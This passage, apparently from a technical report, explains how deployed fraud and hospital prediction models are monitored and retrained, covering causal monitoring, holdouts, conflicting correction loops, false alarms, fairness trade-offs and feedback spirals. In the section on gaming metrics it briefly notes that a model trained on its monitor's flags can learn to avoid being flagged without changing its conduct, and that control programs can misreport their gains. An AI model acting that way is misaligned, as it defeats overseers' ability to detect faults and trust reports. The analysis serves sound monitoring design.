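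Retraining can converge on a bad result. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. A retrained score might settle at 30%. That score prompts a milder treatment, which leaves the patient's risk at 30%, so the prediction matches the outcome. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong.

The monitor should measure how well the model predicts what would happen under a given treatment. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the score, a clinician either books a follow-up visit within five days or discharges the patient without one. Suppose that the model flags 100 patients, that 40 of them would come back without a follow-up,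 and that follow-ups prevent half of these returns. If all 100 get one, only 20 come back. The flag's precision is 40% for patients without a follow-up, which is the case the model was built to predict, but the records show 20%. An automatic loop would treat the difference as decay and retrain the model, which would teach it to miss patients who would return without a follow-up.

Causal monitoring defines two outcomes for each patient, one for each treatment, and treats the one that didn't happen as missing data. It then gives more weight to patients who got a treatment that was unlikely for someone like them. If only one flagged patient in ten goes home without a follow-up, each of those patients counts ten times. This works if clinicians' choices are random, or if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. It also requires that some patients of every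 kind get each treatment, which becomes less likely as the model gets more accurate and clinicians follow it more closely.

Feng and colleagues compared several monitors in simulations where the true risk suddenly rose after 500 patients. The naive monitor, which ignored the effect of treatment, raised an alarm fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because the model's apparent precision had dropped as soon as clinicians began to use it. In other settings it was among the slowest. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-ups, but slowed it when the change affected patients without them, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group.

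A simpler option is to monitor only the patients who got no extra treatment. An earlier paper by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, shows when this is valid. The monitor has to compare patients with the same predicted risk, since untreated patients mostly have low scores. In addition, either the records must include the factors that determined who got treated, or any bias in that choice must stay constant over time. The bias can easily change in a live system, because clinicians come to trust a model more or less as they use it.

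### Letting some cases through at random

The most direct way to recover missing outcomes is to leave the model out of a small random share of decisions. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues at Booking.com, 2021) describes this as a common practice in online commerce, where a company approves a certain percentage of transactions regardless of the model's output and accepts the fraud among them to get unbiased data.

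If the bank lets through a random 1% of the payments it would otherwise block, that is 10 a day, or 300 a month. About 45 of them will be fraudulent, and the other 255 will be honest customers' payments. The estimate of precision is then 15%, give or take four points. After the device input broke, a month's sample would contain about 24 frauds instead of 45, which is a clear drop. The bank would see it roughly two months after the fault, since it needs one month to collect the sample and another to get the labels. Letting through 10% would cut the collection time to three days, but about 450 frauds would go through each month.

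A random sample contains far more fraud if it is drawn from the payments the bank would have blocked than if it is drawn from all traffic. Carcillo and colleagues simulated investigators who could check 100 transactions a day, and replaced five of the riskiest with five chosen at random from all traffic. Detection got significantly worse. Only about 0.2% of the transactions were fraudulent, so five random checks a day would find about one fraud every 100 days. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends a compromise between random and targeted checks, in which insurers pick each claim with a probability proportional to its predicted risk, so that they sometimes investigate lower-ranked claims.

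Some companies can't let suspected fraud through, for legal or commercial reasons. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta, estimates the missing outcomes instead. The best method on a public set of card payments matched each blocked payment with ten unblocked ones that had similar predicted outcomes, and used their actual outcomes. The estimated fraud rate among 100 blocked payments was off by 3.3 percentage points on average. But in simulations where the statistical model had the wrong form, most of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about three times in four. Tocker also warns that broken inputs produce wrong matches. The estimate is therefore least reliable when a fault in the inputs has set off the correction, which is when the company needs it.

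In medicine a holdout means that some patients get no risk score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for a population of N patients, n of them held out, as

k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient with a score from a model trained on n held-out patients. A larger holdout leaves more patients without a score but gives the rest a better model, so under mild assumptions there is a best size in between. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that with a well-chosen holdout and frequent enough updates, the cost in excess of a perfect score grows no faster than N^(2/3). Without a holdout, it grows at least in proportion to N. If the population grows a thousandfold, these bounds grow a hundredfold and a thousandfold respectively. The proof assumes that the true risks keep drifting and that no other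 method can recover them without some lasting bias. The second assumption is more open to dispute. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that records can show how far a score influenced a doctor's decision, while the less resource-intensive forms of causal monitoring depend on records that come close to showing this.

The average also hides who is harmed. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept that a random holdout can break a doctor's duty to the individual patient even if it benefits patients as a whole. Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other people, and a model trained on them would be less accurate for everyone else. Holding out whole hospitals treats neighbours alike but makes care depend on where a patient lives. These objections are much weaker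 for a bank that can refund its customers.

### Gaming the number

So far the metric has gone wrong without anyone exploiting it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. Whether a metric breaks down this way depends on whether there is an easier way to move the number than doing what it stands for, and on who or what could find it. A thermostat's thermometer, for example, stays accurate when the thermostat is given a target, unless somebody who wants the heating off puts a lamp next to it. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is therefore too strong.

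Software can improve a metric without fixing the underlying fault, even though it has no intention to cheat. Suppose that the bank uses its holdout to measure precision and instructs the loop to keep it above 18%. Better data or a repaired input would raise precision by fixing the problem, but the loop can't obtain either. It can raise the cut-off from 90 to 92, which lifts precision past the limit but lets 20 more frauds a day through. Choosing the best result from many options can also make the metric misleading. If the bank tries 20 equally good models and measures the precision of each with a standard error of two points, the winner will look nearly four points better than it is. Similarly, a model trained on what its monitor flags can learn to avoid being flagged without changing its conduct.

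A guardrail metric, a second metric with its own limit, prevents the distortions that its designers anticipated. A limit on missed fraud would stop the loop from raising the cut-off to 92, but it would also give the loop a second threshold to meet.

The people being scored can search too. In strategic classification, as Valdrighi and colleagues define it, individuals change their features to get the prediction they want without changing the true label. (A borrower who pays off old debts to get a loan changes the true label as well, by becoming a better risk.) The usual analysis compares costs and benefits. Suppose a bank blocks payments with a fraud score of 90 or more. If a successful payment is worth $100 to a thief, and each point off the score costs $20, perhaps for a billing address that matches the card, the thief will pay for up to five points. Thieves who start between 90 and 95 therefore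 get under the cut-off, and the bank stops only those who started above 95. To stop the others, it has to lower the cut-off to 85. It then also blocks honest customers who score between 85 and 90, because they don't know their scores and don't pay to lower them.

A loop that holds the blocked share at 1% makes this adjustment automatically. As thieves slip under the cut-off, fewer payments exceed it, so the software lowers the cut-off and blocks mostly honest customers in the thieves' place, which keeps the metric at 1%. Tax and colleagues report that fraudsters keep modifying an attack until it succeeds, and occasionally retry old ones to see whether the defences still work. They add that researchers know little about how fraudsters adapt, so a real bank would find the $20 in the example the hardest number to supply.

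Finally, operators can improve the figures their managers or regulators inspect without improving the system. A team that has to keep its system out of alarm can widen the band, lengthen the averaging window or reclassify a troublesome group of payments as test traffic. Each change may have a legitimate reason. There are clearer cases on public record, including merchants' diluted chargeback rates and clean-ups of Meta's Ad Library. Guardrail metrics help less here because the same people often report both the guardrail and the main metric. If an inspector draws random cases from the raw records without announcing which, operators have little way to improve the results except by improving the system.

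## Several thresholds acting at once

A guardrail metric gives a system a second threshold, and large systems have many more. Correction loops can reverse one another's corrections even if every monitor is accurate and every loop is stable by itself, because a correction that improves one metric usually changes others.

### One lever and two limits

Suppose a payment company's model scores payments from 0 to 1, and its software can set the decision cut-off at 0.6 or 0.7. One monitor tracks fraud losses in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value processed. Another tracks false declines, the share of honest payments that the software blocks.

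| Cut-off | Fraud losses (limit: 10 basis points) | False declines (limit: 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 12 | 1.5% |

When the cut-off is 0.6, false declines exceed their limit, so one loop raises it to 0.7. Fraud losses then exceed their limit, and the other loop lowers it again. The cut-off keeps alternating between these values indefinitely, even without noise, delay or changes in customers' behaviour. Each loop's log shows successful corrections, because every correction brings that loop's own metric back within its limit. Hysteresis can't stop the switching, since neither setting satisfies both limits.

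An intermediate cut-off might meet both limits. If both metrics follow a straight line between the two settings, fraud losses stay within their limit up to a cut-off of 0.65, but false declines stay within theirs only at 0.667 or above, so no cut-off meets both. If false declines drop faster at first and are already at 1.9% at 0.64, that cut-off meets both limits. The company can check this on past data before it switches the loops on. If no cut-off works, it has to relax a limit or get a better model.

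Mobile networks have had this problem for more than a decade. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 papers on programs that tune such networks automatically. When programs try to change the same setting in incompatible ways, the review calls it a direct conflict. For example, one program lowers a setting to move phones out of a crowded cell, while another raises it to keep phones from switching cells too early. The program whose change is overwritten doesn't get the intended improvement, so it makes the change again in the next cycle.

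### Two levers that interfere

Giving each loop its own lever seems like an obvious solution. Suppose the bank controls fraud losses by blocking payments, and controls complaints by changing how many customers have to confirm their identity. In suitable units, the levers have these effects:

| One more unit of | Fraud losses | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | −1 | +0.9 |
| Identity checks | −0.9 | +0.7 |

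Now suppose fraud losses are one unit above target and complaints are on target. The fraud loop adds one unit of blocking, and the complaints loop then removes enough identity checks to bring complaints back down.

| | Excess fraud losses | Excess complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| One more unit of blocking | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1.29 fewer units of identity checks | 1.16 | 0 |

The bank ends up with more fraud than it started with. While the complaints loop holds complaints fixed, each extra unit of blocking costs 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 units of checks, so its full effect on fraud losses is

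−1 + 0.9 × (0.9/0.7) ≈ +0.16

The fraud loop's corrections now increase fraud. The loop responds to the larger excess with more blocking, and the excess doubles in five rounds. Complaints are back on target at the end of each round. An engineer who tested the fraud loop with the complaints loop switched off would find nothing wrong, because blocking would then reduce fraud.

The engineer Edgar Bristol devised the relative gain array in the 1960s to test for this. *On Use of the Moore-Penrose Pseudoinverse for Evaluating the RGA* (2021) defines the relative gain of a lever on a metric as its effect with the other loops off, divided by its effect when the other loops hold their own metrics perfectly steady. For blocking and fraud losses, this is −1 divided by 0.157, or −6.4. A value of 1 is ideal, because it means the other loops make no difference. A negative value means switching them on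 reverses the lever's effect. Engineers calculate the value for every pairing of lever and metric, and look for values close to 1. Some still choose pairings this way, including for a model of a cement plant in *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026).

The bank could swap the levers, using identity checks to control fraud and blocking to control complaints. The relative gain is then 7.4. Both loops correct in the right direction, but an extra unit of checks reduces fraud losses by only 0.12, instead of 0.9, once blocking adjusts to keep complaints constant. Cutting fraud losses by one unit without changing complaints therefore takes 8.2 more units of checks and 6.4 fewer of blocking. Because the two levers have nearly the same effects, the bank would do better to find a different lever, such as faster refunds, which might reduce complaints without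 affecting fraud much.

The result is sensitive to the estimates. If a unit of checks raised complaints by 0.82 instead of 0.7, extra blocking would again reduce fraud, though only by about 0.01. The test also assumes that the other loop can always keep adjusting the number of identity checks. Once the bank has no checks left to remove, complaints rise and blocking works normally again.

Wadud and colleagues describe a similar case in mobile networks, which they call an indirect conflict. One program relieves a crowded cell by moving phones to other cells sooner, which causes more dropped connections. Another program responds by tightening the rules for switching cells, and the cell stays crowded. Engineers can plan for this if they know how each setting affects each metric. If they don't, the conflict is implicit and shows up only as worse performance. Researchers have studied implicit conflicts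 least.

### False alarms add up

More monitors also mean more false alarms, and in a self-correcting system each one can cause an unnecessary change. If each of K independent monitors misfires on a share α of days, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − (1 − α)^K

If 50 monitors each misfire independently on 1% of days, at least one will misfire on about 39% of days, or 144 days a year. If the metrics tend to move together, false alarms fall on fewer days but come in clusters, and they still average one every two days. An unnecessary correction can also push a second metric over its limit and trigger another correction. At Amazon Web Services in October 2025, problems spread from one automated system to the next.

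A misfire rate of 1% may be optimistic. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five drift detectors for 30 simulated days on data that had not drifted. The population stability index, a common measure in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, on about 12 days when it had 150, and on fewer than two when it had 200. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports a simulation with 12 channels, each with a threshold just strict enough to avoid false alarms on two healthy series. Two series were far too few for setting thresholds. On new healthy data, the false-alarm rate of single channels ranged from 4% to 58%, and the rate for the whole set was 98.5%.

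The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of monitors. If the total is to stay at 1% of days, each of the 50 monitors can raise a false alarm on only 0.02% of days. For a metric that follows a bell curve, this moves the alarm threshold from 2.3 standard deviations above normal to 3.5. The probability that a real shift of three standard deviations triggers an alarm on the first day then falls from 75% to 29%, and the average wait for an alarm rises from 1.3 days to 3.4.

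The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, and accepts that a few may be. For each monitor, software calculates a p-value, the probability of a reading at least this extreme if nothing has changed. It sorts the K values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k/K) × α

It then raises an alarm for the k monitors with the smallest p-values. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends this for models with many inputs. With 50 monitors and α = 5%, if only one monitor has a low p-value, that value must be 0.1% or less to raise an alarm, as under Bonferroni. But if ten monitors all have p-values of 1% or less, all ten raise an alarm. The procedure therefore delays alarms less than Bonferroni does when a fault affects many metrics at once.

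Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, measured the slowdown in detection. They simulated 100 data streams, of which 10, 50 or none shifted by half a standard deviation after 100 observations.

| Correction for the number of streams | Unchanged runs with a false alarm | Observations needed to identify 80% of shifted streams |
|---|---|---|
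| None | 97% | 61–68 |
| Bonferroni type | 3% | 104–112 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg type | 3% | 77–85 |

With one reading a day, the Bonferroni type of correction takes about six weeks longer than no correction, and the Benjamini-Hochberg type takes between nine days and three and a half weeks longer.

Acting on the first alarm is also a problem because many statistical guarantees apply only at a time fixed in advance. If a monitor is bound to misfire eventually and nothing ever changes, its first alarm is always false. In the same simulations, one established method was supposed to keep false discoveries to 5% at any fixed time, but its first report was false in 91% of the runs where nothing changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore measure error relative to how long the monitoring lasts. To keep the error within 5% over 400 observations, a team would allow 0.05/400 per observation.

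Some of the lost speed is avoidable. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) sets thresholds by simulating healthy data over a whole monitoring window of 7 or 14 days. In its tests, this method controlled false alarms and generally detected more real changes than standard corrections. Singh also says a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the correction reduces false alarms.

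### Limits that cannot all be met

At the payment company, a better model could have satisfied both limits. Other limits conflict for almost any model, and the best-known examples are about fairness between groups. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives an example with two groups of 100 patients. The outcome that the model is meant to predict occurs in 20 patients in group A and 30 in group B, so the groups' base rates are 20% and 30%.

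| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the outcome | 16 of 20 | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 16 of 80 | 14 of 70 | 27 of 70 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Precision | 50% | 63% | 50% |

If the error rates are the same, a flag means a 50% risk in one group and a 63% risk in the other. Making a flag mean the same thing in both groups nearly doubles the false positive rate in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this. With base rate p,

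false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, only p differs on the right-hand side, so their false positive rates differ too. Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, software that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so an imperfect score could not have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups.

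*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, using three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% should have the outcome. The second is that people with the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people without it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when groups differ, a model can pass any finite list of fairness tests and still fail another one, so adding more monitors never proves that a model is fair.

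These theorems restrict monitors less than they seem to, because an alarm threshold allows some difference. Suppose that the hospital can change the cut-off only for group B and the model separates patients as well as it does in the example. No cut-off keeps both gaps within five percentage points, but any cut-off that gives group B a false positive rate between about 24% and 30% keeps both within ten. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the conflict remains for approximate fairness, but their theorem concerns what happens as the permitted gap shrinks towards zero. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which small tolerances left many models that roughly met conflicting standards. According to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), roughly meeting such standards together tends to get easier as models improve.

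Other approaches avoid the conflict. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) keeps the scores calibrated and equalises error rates only in the separate yes-or-no decisions, and shows that this works for COMPAS. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal precision can both hold if people change their behaviour in response to the classifier, because base rates then also depend on the classifier.

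Base rates also drift. Two limits that a company could meet at launch may become incompatible a year later, even though nothing in the model is broken. The loops would then start working against each other.

### Ways of coordinating the loops

A priority order determines which limit the system enforces when limits conflict. If the payment company ranks fraud losses first, the cut-off stays at 0.6 and the switching stops. But false declines then stay at 3%, so their alarm sounds constantly and staff learn to ignore it. Choosing the order is more a business decision than a technical one, as when Meta limited how much revenue its fraud enforcement could cost.

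Priority rules have the advantage of being simple. Wadud and colleagues found that priority rules had been tested on physical network equipment, while many of the more complex learning methods had run only in simulation or on synthetic data. A newer system, xTRUCE, keeps physical and operator limits fixed and relaxes the programs' other targets in order of priority. It also records the conflict, so staff could see that the targets were incompatible.

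A joint optimiser replaces the separate loops with one calculation. Suppose the payment company decides that one percentage point of false declines is as bad as three basis points of fraud losses. A cut-off of 0.6 then gives a total of 8 + 3 × 3 = 17, and 0.7 gives 12 + 3 × 1.5 = 16.5, so the software sets the cut-off at 0.7, which has the lower total, and keeps it there. If a point of false declines counts as only two basis points, the software sets it at 0.6. The choice depends on weights that people outside the company are unlikely ever to see.

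With several levers, the optimiser also needs estimates of how each one affects each metric. Combes, Altman and Altman (2012), in *Coordination of autonomic functionalities in communications networks*, studied when parallel loops are stable and designed a stabilising method that tolerates noisy measurements. In *Distributed coordination of self-organizing mechanisms in communication networks* (2013), a central server calculates how strongly each loop should respond to each error, and the loops then apply those figures locally. At the bank, this would mean adding 8.2 units of checks and removing 6.4 of blocking for each unit of excess fraud. Such large opposing changes magnify errors in the estimated effects. If a unit of checks raised complaints by 0.75 instead of 0.7, the same changes would add 0.4 units of complaints.

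Some optimisers collect each program's estimate of how much it would gain from different settings, then look for a fair compromise. This allows metric gaming, because a program can misreport its gains. Wadud and colleagues cite a simulation of five cells in which a program that reported false values reduced overall performance by up to 10%. None of the studies they reviewed used an allocation method that makes honest reporting the best strategy.

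Separate time scales let a fast loop settle before a slow one moves. This prevents the loops from reacting to each other's temporary effects, but it does not improve the bank's original pairing. If the complaints loop is fast, the slow fraud loop's lever always has the reversed effect of +0.16. If the fraud loop is fast, the complaints loop has the same problem, because removing identity checks then raises complaints. Separation works only after the bank swaps the levers. In mobile networks, a fast program can also contradict a slow program's policy before the slow one can update it.

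A lock lets only one loop act at a time and makes the others wait until that loop's effect is measurable. This is useful when two loops respond to the same fault. If the blocking and identity-check loops each corrected for the same one unit of excess fraud, together they would remove two units, and a lock would prevent the second correction. A lock would not help the payment company, whose loops already take turns, or the bank, where fraud rose even though each loop waited for the other. It can also be very slow. If fraud labels take thirty days and five loops share a lock, each loop gets a turn about once every five months.

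Other recent research aims to prevent conflicts or to decide which ones need a response. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes an earlier tool, PACIFISTA, that tests control programs in a sandbox and blocks combinations that interfere too much, but can't evaluate individual actions once the programs are running. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes a system that responds to a breached limit by first checking whether another program's latest change caused the breach. At the bank, such a check could trace a jump in complaints to the previous night's extra blocking before the complaints loop removed any identity checks.

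*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) simulated four programs that managed mobility, load, coverage and energy use. Its software resolved 20% of conflicts immediately, postponed 67% and tolerated the rest. The net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of resolving every conflict. That measure favours a system that intervenes rarely, so the total benefit may not have been higher.

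It is uncertain whether these methods would work for fraud models or content filters. Telecom engineers can often list the settings and test them on spare equipment, and many of their measurements arrive within seconds. Even so, Wadud and colleagues found few studies that checked whether resolving a conflict had improved the network. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) notes that learned controllers make conflicts harder to predict because engineers can't read their decision rules in advance. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) lists detecting and resolving conflicts between ethical goals in running software as open research questions.

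## Simulations and laboratory tests of automatic retraining

Retraining has no gain setting, so control theory gives little guidance on when it will help or harm. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on historical or synthetic data, where software updates a model as simulated time passes and researchers count its mistakes. The researchers usually know true outcomes that a bank or hospital would never see, so they can compare the model's real error rate with the one its monitor would show.

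### Retraining with and without a diagnosis

Rauba and colleagues tested their case for diagnosis on a simulated diabetes prediction task. In each run they changed the formula that links traits such as age and body mass to diabetes, and at the same moment corrupted some values in some columns of the data. They compared an untouched model with three standard kinds of update and with their own system, in which a language model proposes causes and repairs. These are some of the accuracies:

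| | 2 columns, 5% corrupted | 8 columns, 5% corrupted | 3 columns, 20% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| New model trained on recent data | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Diagnosis first | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The diagnosing system did better largely because it removed the rows it judged corrupt and retrained on the rest. A fixed rule that deletes implausible values before every retraining might have achieved much of the same gain, but the main comparison doesn't include one, so the results show the benefit of cleaning the data more clearly than the benefit of diagnosing the fault.

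Blind retraining did better than no retraining in all nine settings, because the link between traits and diabetes had really changed and the old model was wrong regardless of data quality. The main table has no case like the sensor malfunction, where conditions stay the same and only the data are bad.

In a second experiment, on five public datasets, Rauba and colleagues delayed the labels and multiplied some inputs by a constant. A newly trained model's accuracy stayed within 0.01 of the untouched model's on every dataset, presumably because the late labels left it nothing useful to learn from. The diagnosing system detected the multiplication and reversed it, which raised accuracy from 0.48 to 0.70 on poker hands but only from 0.53 to 0.56 on airline data. One correction, an ensemble that reused old models, looked harmful. It scored 0.57 on electricity data, against 0.66 for the untouched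 model, though its results varied widely over five runs.

A separate test varied the sensitivity of the drift detector. A more sensitive detector raises more false alarms, and unnecessary retraining can make a model worse. The diagnosing system still did better with a sensitive detector, because it adopted a repair only if the repair performed better on test data than making no change. The test didn't include ordinary retraining, so it supports the safeguard but doesn't measure how much harm false alarms do without it.

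The safeguard needs labelled data from after the change. In further tests, a larger test set led to better choices of repair, and skipping the test lowered accuracy. A bank whose fraud labels arrive after thirty days would have to wait that long for the data or choose a repair without it.

### Hospital models whose mistakes come true

When a model's scores have no effect on outcomes, retraining can be safe and only modestly useful. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed emergency visits from 2018 to 2023 with a model trained on the two years before. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to one without it. Retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave no further improvement,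 with an average of 0.892.

A model in use can change the outcomes it later learns from. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this effect with a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly flags a patient who would have survived, doctors who trust it may give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record then shows a correct prediction. The researchers took data from about 31,000 stays at a Boston hospital, with a death rate of about 10%, and changed some recorded outcomes from survival to death to simulate these cases.

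After each update, software reset the decision cut-off to keep the false positive rate at a chosen level, such as 20%. The true rate rose anyway, for a reason that a simplified example makes clear. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will die whatever happens, and that the model wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. In the worst case all 180 die. The records now show 280 deaths and 720 survivors, none of whom the model flagged, so the measured false positive rate is zero. To bring it back to 20%, the software lowers the cut-off until it also flags 144 of the 720. Among the next 900 patients who could survive, the model wrongly flags 180 + 144 = 324, or 36%. If the model always ranks patients in the same order and the software uses only the latest batch, the true rate in round n is

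1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

where r is the intended rate. For r = 20%, the true rate goes from 20% to 36%, 49% and 59%, while the software keeps resetting the measured rate to 20%.

The simulation also used the original training data, which slows the rise in the false positive rate. In one test, the actual false positive rate kept climbing while AUROC stayed level, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order. A monitor that tracked only AUROC would have missed the problem. Leaving the cut-off fixed made the rise worse.

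Without this feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated, but with the feedback, the model that was never updated did better. The feedback also changed which training data worked best. Earlier research had recommended retraining on the past year alone, since this adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system. With feedback, this was among the worst methods because it discards the records that the model had not affected.

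A hospital would surely notice if recorded deaths nearly tripled, as they do in the simplified example. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and they propose a test for a sudden rise in the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted. The false positive rate rose more slowly when simulated doctors followed only some of the predictions.

A second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), looked for designs that limit the damage. It mostly assumed full automation, in which every false positive becomes a recorded outcome. Starting with a false positive rate of 9% instead of 19% gave better long-run results. At a starting rate of 20%, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than a simple model because it could fit the false labels more closely. Frequent updates did extra harm only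 if the system discarded old data.

Human correction worked better than a stricter cut-off. When people corrected a random half of the errors at a false positive rate of 20%, the model deteriorated less than it did at a rate of 10% without human correction, although the number of false labels at the first update was about the same. A stricter cut-off removes only the errors that scored just above the old cut-off, so the model's most confident mistakes remain. Software was much worse at finding the false labels, and on credit data none of the three methods tested did better than chance.

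### Hospital models that prevent what they predict

Correct predictions can also distort the records, because patients who avoid harm because of a warning then appear to have been at low risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) showed that replacing a score already in use can produce wrong risk estimates for this reason.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, measured the effect in simulations using the records of 130,000 patients at two hospital systems. In one simulation they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model on one period and used it in the next. They changed 5% of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if the warnings had worked, and then retrained the model. They set the cut-off so that the model would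 correctly predict 90% of deaths.

After one retraining, AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model that had no effect on care. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, was 27% instead of 44%. The losses levelled off after one or two rounds. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 60% when the model had no effect on care, 48% when one correct warning in 20 saved a patient, and 41% when half did. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) gives the loss in the published version as 9 to 39 percent. These figures are probably relative, since a fall from 44% to 27% is 17 percentage points, or 39% of the original value.

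Neglect may also explain a good part of this lost specificity. The simulation turned 1% of correctly unflagged patients into deaths, to represent people whom doctors neglect because of a low score. If one patient in ten dies, then among 1,000 patients the warnings save four or five and neglect kills about four. The cut-off has to catch 90% of all deaths, so deaths among low-scoring patients force it down. This explanation assumes that the run with no effect on care included no neglect.

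One model's success can also worsen another model's performance. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict deaths, many of which follow such injuries. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, the first model's warnings prevented 18 at the lowest setting and 185 when half of the correct warnings worked. The new model's specificity was 58% in the first case and 54% in the second, compared with 63% when the first model had never been used. Neither recording which patients had received an intervention nor leaving those patients out fully restored the new model's performance.

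All these results depend on how often a warning changes the outcome, a rate the researchers chose. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied that rate for CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Their observations best matched a simulation in which an alert saved about one patient in ten. At that rate, each simulated retraining changed AUROC by less than 2%, though the losses added up over time.

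That is far less than the drop of almost 10% that Vaid and colleagues found at half the rate. The two studies used different patients, outcomes and assumptions, so neither figure is a good forecast for another hospital. Staff acted on the CHARTwatch alerts, but the retraining was only simulated, to help decide whether to retrain the real model.

### Fraud models that learn from their own decisions

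A bank can create the same spiral as the intensive-care model even if nobody changes their behaviour. Banks often label every blocked application as fraud, although its true outcome is unknown, and train the next model on these labels. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) simulated this practice in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, using more than 500,000 online applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. At each of four monthly steps, software trained a new model and set the cut-off to give a 5% false positive rate, measured on the bank's own labels.

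Measured on the true labels, the share of honest applicants turned away rose from 8% at the first step to 30% at the last among those who gave an older age. Among younger applicants it ended at 15%. The bank would still have believed it was turning away 5% of honest applicants. The formula from the intensive-care example gives 18.5% after four rounds at an intended rate of 5%, so growth of this size needs no special explanation. The gap between the age groups still tended to widen when each had its own cut-off.

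Discarding older records seemed to narrow the difference between the measured and true rates, but it widened the gap between age groups. In the intensive-care simulations, discarding old data had made things worse. Advice on how much history to keep therefore doesn't transfer easily from one system to another.

Pombal and colleagues also simulated fraudsters who adapt. They added two invented inputs that helped identify fraud in one group during training and became useless afterwards. Of 50 candidate models, those that did best on the old data were neither the most accurate nor the fairest after the change. These models had relied so heavily on the two inputs that they failed to learn useful patterns in the rest of the data. An automatic system that always promotes the candidate with the best past score would have chosen one of these models.

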